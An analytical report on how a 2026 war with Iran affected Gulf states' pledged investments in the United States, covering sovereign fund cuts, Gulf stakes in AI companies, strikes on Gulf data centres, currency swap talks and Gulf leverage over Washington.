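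The war does not explain all of this. PIF had been weighing an exit from LIV before the fighting began, according to a Financial Times report cited by Middle East Eye. Kristian Ulrichsen of Rice University told Newsday that Saudi Arabia had been scaling back its largest projects for two years. PIF's governor, Yasir Al Rumayyan, said the fund had been reassessing its priorities before the war, according to the law firm Steptoe. But he also said the war "would add more pressure to reposition some priorities", Middle East Eye reported.

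| Saudi decision | Signs of an earlier cause | Signs that the war mattered |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller foreign share for PIF** | Reassessment already under way; US shareholdings falling since 2021 | Al Rumayyan's remark about added pressure |
| **End of LIV Golf funding** | PIF was considering an exit before the war | PIF cited "current macro dynamics" |
| **Other sports cuts** | Two years of scaling back; poor returns | Several came within weeks of one another in the spring |
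| **Metropolitan Opera funding** | None reported | Saudi officials gave the war as the reason |

The Metropolitan Opera in New York is the best example of an American organisation losing Saudi money because of the war. Saudi Arabia pulled out of a $200 million deal to support it, and the opera's general manager, Peter Gelb, said Saudi officials had blamed the damage to their economy and the blocked strait. "They are only doing the projects that are essential," he told the New York Times, in remarks carried by Spill. That explanation may be incomplete, since a government can use war as an excuse to drop something it no longer wants. The sum is also tiny compared with the investment pledges, and a new Saudi factory or data centre in America would be harder to dismiss as inessential than an opera subsidy.

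These decisions look more like a budget precaution than a threat to Trump. Most of the sports cuts fell on events in Saudi Arabia or on international tours, and cutting snooker would be an unlikely first step for a government trying to put pressure on the White House. LIV had already been losing Saudi support.

### Qatar and Kuwait

The Qatar Investment Authority was the only one of the five big spenders to slow its investing in the first three months of the war. It invested about $2 billion less per quarter than before, according to The National. The slowdown is unsurprising because Qatar had lost most of its export income. The fund still put almost all of the $3.45 billion it invested into developed markets.

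That amount is hard to reconcile with Finance Minister Al Kuwari's statement in May that Qatar had committed more than $10 billion since the war began, mostly in the United States. He may have counted investments by other state bodies, money that Qatar will pay over several years, or promises to private investment funds, which often stay confidential. If he was right, Global SWF missed most of Qatar's wartime commitments, and its figures for the other countries could have similar gaps. If he was exaggerating, Qatar pulled back more than its government admitted. The monthly Treasury data can't settle the question because they don't cover Qatar's long-term holdings.

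Kuwait made no pledge to Trump in 2025, so it had no announced total to meet. The Kuwait Investment Authority is not among the five funds in Global SWF's wartime breakdown. The authority invested $6 billion in AI and digital technology in 2025, more than Qatar's fund, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Its officials have said little publicly about their American plans since the war began.

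Kuwait's US assets grew by $40 billion, and the Treasury's figures show no large Kuwaiti sales, although Saudi Arabia and the UAE did sell. Kuwait has the worst growth forecast of the four, so if an immediate need for cash had driven the sales, it would probably have been among the largest sellers. Its large fund most likely allowed it to wait, though the figures could also have missed sales made through offshore companies.

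### The September report

On 14 September 2026, Press TV's *War on Iran threatens Persian Gulf states' $4 trillion commitments to US* claimed that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE might put domestic spending ahead of nearly $4 trillion in commitments. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an interest in persuading Americans that the war is costing them money. It attributed the claim to a report that its summary did not name, and the original report has not been found.

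The pledges do total about $3.8 trillion if the larger Saudi figure is used. But the claim was a forecast that the states "may" change their priorities, and it included no cancelled contract or announced withdrawal.

Others had made similar forecasts months earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that the war could reduce the supply of Gulf dollars to American technology companies. In March DW suggested that Gulf investment policies could soon change. It noted that the Gulf states had spent roughly $100 billion in Africa over a decade and had bailed out neighbours such as Egypt. Those countries have less to offer in return than the United States, and they may well be the first to lose Gulf money.

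The prediction about domestic spending is the most believable part of the September claim, especially for Saudi Arabia, where PIF had adopted that policy in April. In October AGSI found that Gulf funds were taking on larger roles at home, but said the trend predated the war and was "far from clear cut". Global SWF's October forecast of a near-record year, with nearly half of the investment going to the US, is hard to reconcile with a general withdrawal from the US.

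Two weeks before the Press TV story, Andrew Leber told NOTUS that no Arab state had threatened Trump that it would withdraw its investments. He thought this was a weakness in the Gulf's approach, since investments give a state influence only if it is willing to withdraw them. His remark could not rule out a private threat. A government could also fall behind on its pledge without threatening anything, and neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE would have to admit this soon, because the deadline is 2029 for the original Saudi pledge and about 2035 for the Emirati one.

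## What the review meant for AI investment

Gulf funds kept investing in American AI companies after the review became public. Investors from Abu Dhabi and Qatar put money into OpenAI and Anthropic during the war, and by November an Emirati group seemed likely to be the largest backer of OpenAI's latest funding round. The war did more harm to the data centres that American companies own or plan in the Gulf, because Iranian drones could reach them.

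### Two kinds of exposure

In April, Mallaby and Patterson's *Is the Gulf Still the Capital of Capital?* described how AI had tied the Gulf and the United States together. Gulf funds supplied capital to American technology firms, directly or through investment managers such as KKR. American firms were building data centres in the Gulf, sometimes with their own money and sometimes with the Gulf's.

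A Gulf finance ministry that needed cash could cut investment in the United States. It had no reason to cut AI projects in its own country, which brought in American chips, engineers and capital. The danger to those projects came from Iran, and from American boards that might decide the region was no longer safe enough.

### Gulf stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

The most active Gulf investor in AI is MGX, which Abu Dhabi launched with Mubadala and the Emirati technology company G42 as founding partners. It owns stakes in three competing AI companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Elon Musk's xAI, which has since merged with SpaceX. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) has been an investor in Anthropic since September 2025.

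Saudi Arabia's largest known stake of this kind is the Public Investment Fund's $26 billion holding in SpaceX. Since the merger, that holding has included an interest in xAI and in SpaceX's business of leasing computers to other AI companies. Much of the holding's value may still come from rockets and satellites.

*UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026) lists MGX's part in the first four rounds below, and QIA (2026) announced its part in the two Anthropic rounds. Neither fund disclosed how much it paid, so the last column is an estimate.

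| Round in 2026 | Size | Gulf investors include | Estimated Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI, January** | $20 billion | MGX | Unknown |
| **Anthropic, February** | $30 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA | Unknown |
| **OpenAI, March** | $122 billion | MGX (co-leader) | 7% at most, probably about 2% |
| **Anthropic, May** | $65 billion | MGX, QIA | Probably 5% or less |
| **OpenAI, November** | $11 billion received, up to $20 billion expected | MGX and other Emirati investors | Probably at least 10% |

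The review could have affected only a small part of OpenAI's March round. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the first $110 billion on 27 February, the day before the war began, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. Other investors supplied the remaining $12 billion. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported that over $3 billion had come from individual investors, so MGX could have contributed at most about $9 billion, or 7% of the total.

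The real figure was almost certainly much lower, because more than 20 other institutions contributed to that sum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) named MGX as one of five firms jointly leading a final slice of about $10 billion. If those five had split it equally, MGX would have paid about $2 billion.

OpenAI may have hoped for more Gulf money. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited state-backed funds in Abu Dhabi to raise money for a round of at least $50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026). But the three large technology investors had already taken most of the round before the first strike, so the war can't explain the Gulf's small share. MGX's commitment became public on 24 March, less than two weeks after a Gulf official told Reuters that three states were reassessing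 their investments.

Anthropic (2026) named 31 investors in its May round, including MGX, apart from the cloud companies that supplied $15 billion. If the 31 had split the other $50 billion equally, each would have invested about $1.6 billion. Even if MGX and QIA both invested that much, the Gulf would have supplied only 5% of the round. The firms that led the round probably invested more than the average, leaving less for the others, and Anthropic did not name QIA, which suggests a smaller stake. A small QIA stake would also be consistent with Global SWF's count, which found only $3.39 billion of QIA deals in all developed markets from March through May.

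The Gulf's role was larger in the autumn. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion, and in early October it was in talks with MGX and the American asset manager BlackRock (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*). By 6 November it had cut the target by at least a third. That day, a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, reported that the Emirati group had promised billions of dollars, while SoftBank and the American fund Coatue were discussing hundreds of millions each. The first $11 billion reached OpenAI the same day (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Up to $9 billion more could follow. If "billions" means at least $2 billion, the group's share of the whole round is at least 10% and could be several times that.

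MGX now invests foreign as well as Emirati money. In the summer it closed a $49 billion AI fund, for which Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors for the first time (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). MGX can therefore keep making deals quickly while Abu Dhabi pays for less of them, so a cut in the emirate's own contribution would be hard to see from outside.

MGX also had a financial reason to stay. It bought more shares when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November. At the close on 19 November, its stake had a paper gain of about $20 billion, according to Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. A government looking for cuts would be unlikely to start with this investment, though it might have been tempted to sell some of the stake.

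### The fear that AI companies would run short of money

In the spring, many of these deals had not yet been made, and a shortage looked possible. Patterson argued in *Disappearing Gulf Capital* that governments with damaged infrastructure and lower income would keep more money at home. American technology companies would then have to borrow more for their AI projects, and their shareholders were already nervous about debt. When Meta announced a $30 billion bond sale in October 2025, its shares fell more than 20% in a week. Because technology companies make up so much of the American stock market, their troubles could spread.

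Patterson saw no obvious replacement for Gulf money. China was once a major source of capital, but its direct investment in the United States fell from over $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025. Norway's fund doesn't buy stakes in private companies, and Japanese institutions tend to be cautious. Patterson didn't expect Gulf investment to stop entirely, but told Mallaby that even a cut of a quarter or a third would have "a very material impact".

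The fundraising totals suggest that this was too pessimistic for AI companies as a group. They raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Dealroom that Ya Libnan published. Gulf state funds invested about $26 billion in the United States in the same period, across all industries. Even if all of that money had gone to AI companies, it would have been about 6% of what they raised, and losing a third of it would have reduced their total by about 2%.

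This comparison leaves out Gulf money that reaches AI through investment managers, such as the $20 billion the Saudi fund put into a Blackstone infrastructure fund. It is also a poor measure of how much a company may need a particular investor at a particular moment. OpenAI has more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, according to a report cited by Deutscher. The $11 billion it received in November would cover less than 2% of that. If the Emirati group had withdrawn in October, OpenAI would probably have had to sell shares at a lower price or raise less.

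### What tighter terms look like

In December the Council on Foreign Relations judged that Gulf capital was still funding the American AI build-out, "but on tighter terms", and that China was offering cheaper alternatives. Private investment agreements are rarely published, so OpenAI's autumn funding round offers the best public view of such bargaining.

OpenAI first asked for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* that it accepted $1.25 trillion in late October after some investors objected. At the lower valuation, the same sum buys about 12% more of the company. The report did not identify the investors who objected, and they may not have been Emirati. Investors also had a reason to object that was unrelated to the war, because the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that OpenAI's revenue was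 lower than they had believed.

OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, one person told CNBC. A deal would suit both sides. If Emirati funds invested $3 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI then rented Emirati data centres for $1 billion a year, the country would receive as much as it had invested within three years, and the funds would still own their shares. There are no reports that the investment depended on the computing deal, but an investor that is also a supplier can ask for both a stake and a computing contract.

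In Saudi Arabia, the tightening reduced the money available for foreign investment rather than changing the terms of a particular deal. The Public Investment Fund lowered the share of its investments that it makes abroad in April, and American AI companies have since had to compete with every other foreign project for less money.

Gulf investors could ask for all of this before signing, so none of it required a force majeure clause.

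### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian drones hit three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the UAE and one was in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services in a region of 50 million people, according to CSIS. Amazon advised customers to consider moving workloads out of the Middle East.

A workload is whatever a customer runs on the rented computers, such as a bank's payment system. Cloud companies normally spread a region's computers over several sites so that workloads can keep running if one site is lost. That works well against fires and power cuts, which seldom strike two sites at once, but an air attack can strike more than one site at the same time.

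Amazon's advice to move was fairly easy to follow for a business that only needed its website to work. It was much harder for a bank or a ministry that had to keep its data in the country. Gulf governments had wanted local data centres partly to control their own data, so they now had to choose between keeping that control and making the data more secure.

Iran also published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir sites. It called the targets legitimate military infrastructure. CSIS reports that the Amazon systems serving Gulf banks and public services were also processing targeting data for American military operations. If so, Gulf customers were sharing those systems with the US military, and Gulf governments had little control over the arrangement.

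### What happened to the planned data centres

Before the war, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE were together aiming for 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI computing capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The most ambitious project is the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts. It includes Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and its partners. Stargate UAE is named after a $500 billion American venture in which MGX is a partner.

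When G42, OpenAI and their partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, they said its first 200 megawatts, 4% of the campus's planned total, would go live in 2026. The National reported that the UAE received its first shipment of advanced Nvidia processors weeks before Khaldoon Al Mubarak visited Washington in June. Al Mubarak said then that the partnership "continues to deliver" but gave no figure for working capacity, so it is unclear whether the project will meet the 2026 target. The October talks on extra capacity are better evidence that the project is going ahead, because OpenAI would have little reason to seek more computers from a country it planned to leave.

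In Saudi Arabia the main developer is Humain, an AI company set up by the Public Investment Fund. In November 2025 it signed deals with AMD, Cisco, xAI and two other American firms for almost 3 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. Nvidia was to supply up to 600,000 processors. These figures are prewar plans and don't show how much Humain has built.

The kingdom also planned a $5 billion data-centre zone on the Red Sea, which it marketed to European companies. Its location avoids the Strait of Hormuz, but it has been at risk from the Houthis since July.

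Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed during the war that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with QIA would go ahead. CSIS takes this as a sign that long-term state investors are not retreating. It is a modest sign, since confirming a partnership is easy and leaves both partners free to build slowly. Still, Qatar had lost most of its gas income by then and would have had an easy excuse to postpone.

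Demand from the United States may help all these projects. In September, AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* described Silicon Valley companies exploring whether to move some computing abroad, with Saudi Arabia and the UAE competing for the business. The Gulf has land and energy, and companies that struggle to build data centers at home may accept some risk of war to get them.

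### War risk in new contracts

The war has not stopped data-centre investment in the Middle East, but negotiators are examining force majeure clauses much more closely, according to Law360's *How Iran War Is Complicating Middle East Data Center Deals*. The contracts are private, but the likely disputes can be inferred from general law and how a data centre makes money.

In a hypothetical case, an American cloud company rents a data centre in Abu Dhabi for ten years at $200 million a year, and a drone wrecks the building's power supply, which takes six months to repair. A typical force majeure clause would excuse the owner for failing to provide the building, but it might not excuse the tenant from paying. The tenant would then owe $100 million for computers it could not use. If the contract suspended the rent instead, the owner would lose the $100 million and still have to repay its lenders.

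Before the war, the owner and tenant might have used a standard clause to settle who bears losses from war. Now each has good reason to insist that the other bear them, or to share the cost of insuring against them. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owner needs separate cover. Insurers tend to sell that for a year or a few years at a time, but the lease lasts ten, so a bank lending to the project cannot know the price of cover in year five or whether anyone will sell it.

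Force majeure clauses now have to be more specific, since nobody signing today can call the war unforeseeable. Careful parties would name drone attacks, closed airspace and a blocked strait, and would say whether each must prevent the work or only delay it to trigger the clause. Chips can arrive by air, but the strait still matters because heavy equipment such as transformers normally comes by sea. The tenant would also want the right to leave after a long outage.

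Force majeure became important for AI investment, but mostly for projects in the Gulf, where negotiators were arguing over it so that companies would keep signing new contracts.

### More autonomy, the same investments?

CSIS predicts that Gulf governments will seek more independence from Washington without breaking with it, and that this is "unlikely to redirect Gulf technology investment". It argues that close alignment made the Gulf a target in a war its governments did not start, so they will want a greater say in decisions that affect their security. But they also want modern industries and jobs for young populations, and in CSIS's view American technology is still the best way to get them.

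The funding rounds support the second half of the prediction, but the first half is less convincing. CSIS presents Qatar and Kuwait as models because they kept more distance from Israel and Washington, and it says Iran attacked them less fiercely than the UAE. Yet most of the damaged energy facilities were in Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, and the Qatari and Kuwaiti recessions are far deeper than the Emirati one. Qatar also hosts a large American air base, so it was never very distant from Washington. A Gulf ruler could reasonably conclude that caution gave little protection.

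The UAE, which CSIS describes as having made the most explicit bet on alignment, has since tied itself more closely to American AI while adding other partners. The week of his Washington visit, Al Mubarak also joined President Emmanuel Macron to expand an Emirati-backed AI campus in France. MGX and its French partners plan up to 3 gigawatts of capacity there, and Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, will get priority access. This looks like the kind of independence CSIS has in mind, since the UAE gains an alternative without giving up anything in the United States.

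China would be a more serious alternative, but harder to combine with American chips. In November, The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* warned that significant loopholes remained in the Gulf even after new American rules to address the risks of Chinese technology. A Gulf state that turned to Chinese suppliers for its AI projects could lose access to Nvidia's best processors. As long as those processors are better than Chinese ones, that risk is a stronger reason to keep investing in America than any pledge made in 2025.

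## How Washington responded

No American official is known to have said publicly that the review changed US policy. Donald Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, came closest in April 2026, when each mentioned Gulf money in the United States while discussing lending dollars to the UAE. Trump also said in August that he had called off an attack on Iran because Gulf leaders asked him to, but accounts of those conversations do not mention investment. Claims that the White House feared losing Gulf money come from reporters' anonymous sources.

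### Anonymous accounts of alarm

The first claim of a White House reaction came from a Gulf adviser, who told the Financial Times that the prospect of a review had caught the White House's attention. The adviser worked for a government that might have wanted that attention. The Express Tribune's *Financial strain from ME war force Gulf countries to rethink investments* repeated the claim but credited the Financial Times, so it is not a second source.

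Politico published a stronger account in late March, citing a source who said Gulf governments had warned they were "a couple weeks away from having to repatriate tens of billions of dollars" from the United States, and that this had "really freaked people out". The source expected such a withdrawal to be destabilising and to undercut Trump's investment goals. Raw Story's *Trump admin 'freaked out' as Iran war threatens to pull plug* describes the source as a former administration official who knew about the discussions. AlterNet's *Trump admin 'really freaked out' by hundreds of billions in Iran war costs* and Semafor cite only a person familiar with internal conversations. Both descriptions could fit the same person, but a former official may have heard of the warning second-hand.

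The source said the Gulf states would *have to* bring money home, which is different from threatening to. A government running short of dollars might give such a warning whatever it thought of the war. The account therefore fits a budget precaution at least as well as a message to Trump. It is also consistent with Andrew Leber's later statement that no Arab state had threatened to withdraw its investments.

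The amount was realistic, since Treasury data show that Saudi and Emirati investors sold about $34 billion more of US assets than they bought in the first months of the war. But the data include private investors and can't show whether any government was acting on a warning. AlterNet's introduction raised the possible loss to "hundreds of billions", ten times what the source had said.

### What officials said in public in March

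On 13 March, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called for an end to the war. "We should probably find the off-ramp," he said on a podcast, according to Fortune (2026). He argued that Iran's military was already devastated and that investors wanted the United States to declare victory and leave. Sacks had obvious reasons to care about Gulf capital, but neither argument depended on it. Trump was escalating the war at the time. He had ordered an attack on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil-export terminal, and sent 2,500 more Marines to the region.

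Two weeks later, around the time of Politico's account, Trump spoke at the Saudi wealth fund's conference in Miami. He praised the "bravery" of five Gulf states and called the Saudi crown prince a "warrior" (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026, *America’s Arab allies privately urge America to finish the job in Iran*). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on television that Iran's neighbours had all supported the American campaign.

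US and Arab officials told Middle East Eye that the administration also wanted several Gulf states to hire American companies to rebuild what Iran had damaged. Some officials in Washington evidently still saw the Gulf states as customers with money to spend. Mathews reported in *Trump administration pitching US companies to rebuild Gulf infrastructure hit by Iran* that one Arab official found the request "a little tone-deaf".

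### The currency swap talks

The talks about a currency swap line are the best candidate for American help that had something to do with Gulf investment.

Suppose the UAE's central bank needs $10 billion because tankers cannot leave the Gulf and oil is bringing in fewer dollars. It has promised to exchange dirhams for dollars at a fixed rate, so it can't let the dirham fall. It could raise the money by selling $10 billion of US government bonds. With a swap line, it could keep the bonds and give the United States about 36.7 billion dirhams in exchange for $10 billion. Some months later, it would return the dollars with interest and get its dirhams back.

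Bessent told a Senate subcommittee on 22 April that swap lines existed partly "to prevent the sale of the U.S. assets in a disorderly way", according to *Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines* (Lawder, 2026). He did not say that any Gulf state had threatened to sell, but he publicly treated large Gulf sales as something the United States had an interest in avoiding.

The Wall Street Journal had revealed the talks three days earlier, citing unnamed US officials. Khaled Mohamed Balama, the governor of the UAE's central bank, had raised the idea with Bessent and the Federal Reserve in Washington the week before. The Emiratis said they had avoided the worst economic effects of the war but might need a lifeline later, according to *UAE in talks with U.S. for possible financial lifeline, WSJ says* (Mijares Torres, 2026). They had not made a formal request, but Bessent told the senators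 that "many of our Gulf allies have requested swap lines", so either the requests arrived that week or he was using "requested" loosely.

Trump confirmed on 21 April that he was considering a currency swap with the UAE, although he was surprised that the Emiratis would want one "because they are really rich". Recalling his 2025 visit, he said, "I got them to invest $1tn in the United States," and added that he would help them if he could, according to MEED's *Trump confirms UAE currency swap talks*. This is the clearest public link he made between Gulf investment and American help, though he sounded grateful for the promised money rather than worried about losing it.

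The Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, wrote the same day that anyone who thought the UAE required "external financial backing" had misread the facts. He listed more than $2 trillion of sovereign investments, over $300 billion of foreign currency at the central bank and about $1.5 trillion of bank deposits, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE ambassador rejects external funding claims, cites Dh7.34 trillion in assets* (2026). He also said the UAE had already invested more than $1 trillion in America, though Trump seemed to be talking about the 2025 pledge rather than existing investments.

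Al Otaiba did not deny that talks were taking place. A country can be solvent and still want a swap line if much of its wealth is hard to sell quickly. But the central bank's $300 billion was much easier to use, so an urgent need for cash was unlikely.

#### The Treasury and the Federal Reserve

The United States had two ways to provide the dollars, both awkward. The Treasury could use its Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve for intervening in currency markets, or the Federal Reserve could lend through its own swap lines. The National (2026) explained who would have to approve each option, and Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break* (2026) compared the amounts available.

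| | Treasury | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| **Money available** | About $218 billion | No fixed limit; nearly $600 billion in use at the peak in December 2008 |
| **Who decides** | The Treasury secretary, without Congress | The seven board members and the president of the New York Fed |
| **Earlier use** | $1.5 billion for Uruguay in 2002; $20 billion for Argentina in 2025 | Rich allies and a few large emerging economies |
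| **Problem in the Emirati case** | The fund is smaller than the UAE's own reserves | The White House cannot order the Fed to agree |

The Atlantic Council reported that the administration was considering using the Treasury's fund to lend to the UAE. Experts told Semafor that the fund's size was a problem (*Questions swirl over UAE currency swap*, 2026). Lending the UAE the entire fund would have increased its central bank's holdings by less than three-quarters. The Fed could lend more, but it had always justified swap lines as a way to protect American banks from dollar shortages abroad. Axios found no explicit role for geopolitics in the transcripts of the Fed's 2007 and 2008 meetings. Kevin Warsh, then seeking confirmation as Fed chair, seemed open to a change and told senators that the Fed need not be strictly independent in international finance.

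A swap also carries some risk for the lender. If the borrower fails to return the dollars, the United States is left with a foreign currency that may have lost value. Analysts at Evercore, an investment bank, therefore described swaps as, in effect, dollar loans secured by other currencies.

#### Why the UAE might have asked

In April, most analysts thought the Gulf states were not yet short of dollars, but they disagreed about why the UAE wanted a swap line. Axios' *Why Gulf countries are seeking dollar help* (2026) collected several of their explanations. Vishal Khanduja of Morgan Stanley thought Gulf governments were preparing for a possible shortage, and that publicity helped by reassuring investors. Brad Setser of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the UAE wanted to "send a message to the administration" that it was unhappy about bearing the costs of Trump's decisions without enough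 consultation or compensation.

Setser's explanation is important because he specialises in international finance and attributes to the UAE the same kind of signalling that others had seen in the March review. But he was interpreting the request, not reporting what any Emirati had said. A request for compensation would also send a different message from a call for peace.

Evercore's analysts wrote that swaps could "at the margin" help Gulf states deliver the investments they had pledged in 2025, which the White House had boasted about. On their account, Trump would have had a political reason to agree, because a swap might protect his headline investment figures. The analysts had no evidence that the White House had considered this possible benefit.

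Bessent was interested in swap lines before the war. In July 2025 he told Bloomberg that he wanted to "create a big dollar funding market in the Middle East" and offer swaps to countries that the Fed did not cover, according to Treasury & Risk (2026). Two days after the Senate hearing, he wrote that new lines would strengthen the dollar's dominance and counter rival payment systems, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Casts Potential New Swap Lines as Boost to Dollar’s Role* (2026). The war gave him a chance to pursue a policy he already favoured, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence that the review had frightened him.

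In early May an Emirati minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, confirmed that talks on a currency swap line were continuing. He presented a swap line as a mark of status, saying that the United States offered them to an "elite group" of five and that the UAE was discussing whether to join it, Nukta reported. He gave no size or timetable, according to The Standard's *UAE says it is discussing currency swap line with US*. By June a think tank was warning that Trump's use of the dollar as a foreign policy tool could damage the currency's special status, according to Bove's *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* (2026). The two countries do not appear to have announced a signed agreement. If the Emiratis had hoped to exchange continued investment for dollars, they had publicly received little more than friendly remarks.

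### Gulf leaders who wanted the war to continue

Madhani and colleagues reported at the end of March that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Bahrain had privately urged Trump to keep fighting until Iran's leadership or behaviour changed significantly, according to US, Gulf and Israeli officials. A Gulf diplomat said that the UAE was pressing for a ground invasion and that Kuwait and Bahrain also favoured one. Qatar and Oman preferred diplomacy.

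The Council on Foreign Relations had an economic explanation for this. Gulf states need foreign workers, tourists and technology companies, who will stay away if Iran can strike at any time. But Arab Center Washington DC thought claims that the Saudi and Emirati leaders had encouraged Trump in private deserved "serious skepticism", because such personal diplomacy is hard to observe.

If the reports are right, at the end of March all of the four large Gulf economies except Qatar wanted the war to continue. Three of the four had taken part in the discussions behind the review, so at least two of those three were later asking for more fighting. Their views may have changed, because the same officials said Gulf leaders were angry at the start of the war about the lack of warning. The review could therefore have begun as a protest in the first week, but it is hard to see it as a sustained joint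 campaign for a ceasefire.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE were also quarrelling with each other, which would have made it harder for them to agree on a common threat. Rubio told both governments that Washington would not take sides, and Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and envoy, also stayed out of the dispute, according to Axios.

### The June memorandum and the fund for Iran

Some Gulf leaders had begun to lose faith in a quick victory by the time the United States and Iran first held talks in April. A senior European official said this change came when they realised that Iran's government would neither fall nor reopen the strait, according to *Frustration with Trump grows among U.S.’s Persian Gulf allies, officials say* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

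The memorandum that Washington and Tehran signed in June gave these leaders little of what they had asked for. In March the Saudis had said that a settlement must destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities, end its support for armed groups abroad and stop it from ever closing the strait again. Bader Al-Saif, a historian at Kuwait University, called the memorandum "a joke" because it did not deal with the missiles or the armed groups. Its terms suggest that Gulf wealth had bought little influence over American policy.

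The investment discussed in the negotiations was to go to Iran. The framework outlined a $300 billion private fund to encourage it, according to an unnamed source quoted by Reuters and carried in Arab News' *Iran deal includes $300 billion fund* (2026). The source said investors had already committed more than half of the money, and that the fund was meant to give both sides an economic reason to conclude a final agreement.

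It is unclear whose money this was. Gulf funds are an obvious guess, given the size of the sum. If so, the plan would have asked them to help rebuild a country that was bombing them, with money they could otherwise have invested at home or in America. The source does not connect the fund to the March review. The 60 days for negotiations ran out in August without a final agreement, so the incentive failed.

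### The cancelled attack in August

Trump made his clearest statement about Gulf influence on 2 August, when he told reporters that he had planned "the biggest attack since World War II" for that day but had dropped it at the urging of Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE (Madhani and Magdy, 2026, *After canceling Iran strikes, Trump says negotiations will resume Monday afternoon*). Trump had asked the Saudi crown prince directly whether he wanted the attack. The Gulf leaders answered that they would prefer a deal, "because you don't know where these attacks lead".

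Trump explained that the attack "would have been disastrous for them". A person briefed on the call said the crown prince had warned that Iran might retaliate against Gulf states and severely damage the world economy. Saudi officials had also told the administration that Kuwait was more vulnerable than its neighbours to attacks by Iranian-backed militias in Iraq.

These reasons would have been persuasive even from allies that had made no investment pledges. The pledges may have made Trump more willing to listen to the crown prince, but neither Trump nor the person briefed on the call mentioned them. Besides the Gulf lobbying, Trump attributed the decision to a request from unnamed Iranian officials to hold off and to his belief that a deal was close. He had announced such halts several times before, but the fighting had resumed.

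It resumed again on 30 August, with the US military citing an imminent threat to civilian ships in the strait. Anna Jacobs Khalaf of the Arab Gulf States Institute told NOTUS that Gulf governments were "under no illusions anymore about their influence with Trump" but would keep asking him to de-escalate. In Leber's view, they had wrongly bet that Trump would care more about making money than about not conceding a loss to Iran.

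Gulf leaders tried again in September, when they met Trump at the United Nations in New York. He had just told the General Assembly that he might "annihilate the Islamic Republic". According to Hancock (2026), in *Trump faces Gulf pressure for diplomacy as world leaders gather*, they were expected to ask him not to escalate, and probably also to request firmer security guarantees. His envoys met the Iranians for three hours that week, in the first direct talks since June, but made no breakthrough. The crown prince also reportedly wanted American strikes on the Houthis, who were advancing towards the Red Sea strait that Saudi oil exports depended on, but Trump declined.

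He cancelled one attack when Gulf leaders asked him to but refused to begin another when the crown prince wanted it. He may have made both decisions for his own reasons.

### Did the investments give the Gulf leverage?

The Gulf states arguably had leverage over Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations argued in the spring that a pullback would hurt American technology firms and investment managers, which rely on Gulf capital and have influence in Washington. Bessent's statement about disorderly sales suggests that he took the risk to American markets seriously. Gulf governments are also among the largest buyers of American weapons. A Reuters column on the Gulf's options suggested that Saudi Arabia could make its point by buying more arms in Europe. The kingdom already works with Chinese and Turkish drone makers as it tries to spend half of its defence budget domestically by 2030.

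Arab Center Washington DC concluded that the Gulf states had little real leverage, because a rushed sale would hurt their funds more than the US economy and they own too little US government debt to affect American borrowing costs much. Its article puts the Gulf's share of US Treasury securities at 2–3%, compared with Japan's 13%. Those figures appear to be shares of foreign-held debt, so the Gulf's share of the whole market would be even smaller.

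This argument is convincing against a sell-off but weaker against a refusal to invest more. A fund that sells $20 billion of private holdings at a 20% discount loses $4 billion immediately. If it declines to make its next $20 billion of American investments, it loses only whatever extra return they would have earned. A slowdown is also easy to deny, but Washington may not notice it or may blame it on the war, in which case the threat would have no influence.

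The Gulf states have used their money successfully for narrower purposes. According to Arab Center Washington DC, their investments, and the resulting ties with Kushner, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff and technology executives, helped Saudi Arabia and the UAE obtain licences for advanced American chips. Such licences also suit American sellers, whereas ending the war on Gulf terms would have required Trump to give up some of his own aims. The center doubts that personal ties were strong enough for that, and suggests that the investments may instead have encouraged the administration to see the Gulf as "a piggy bank to draw from at will".

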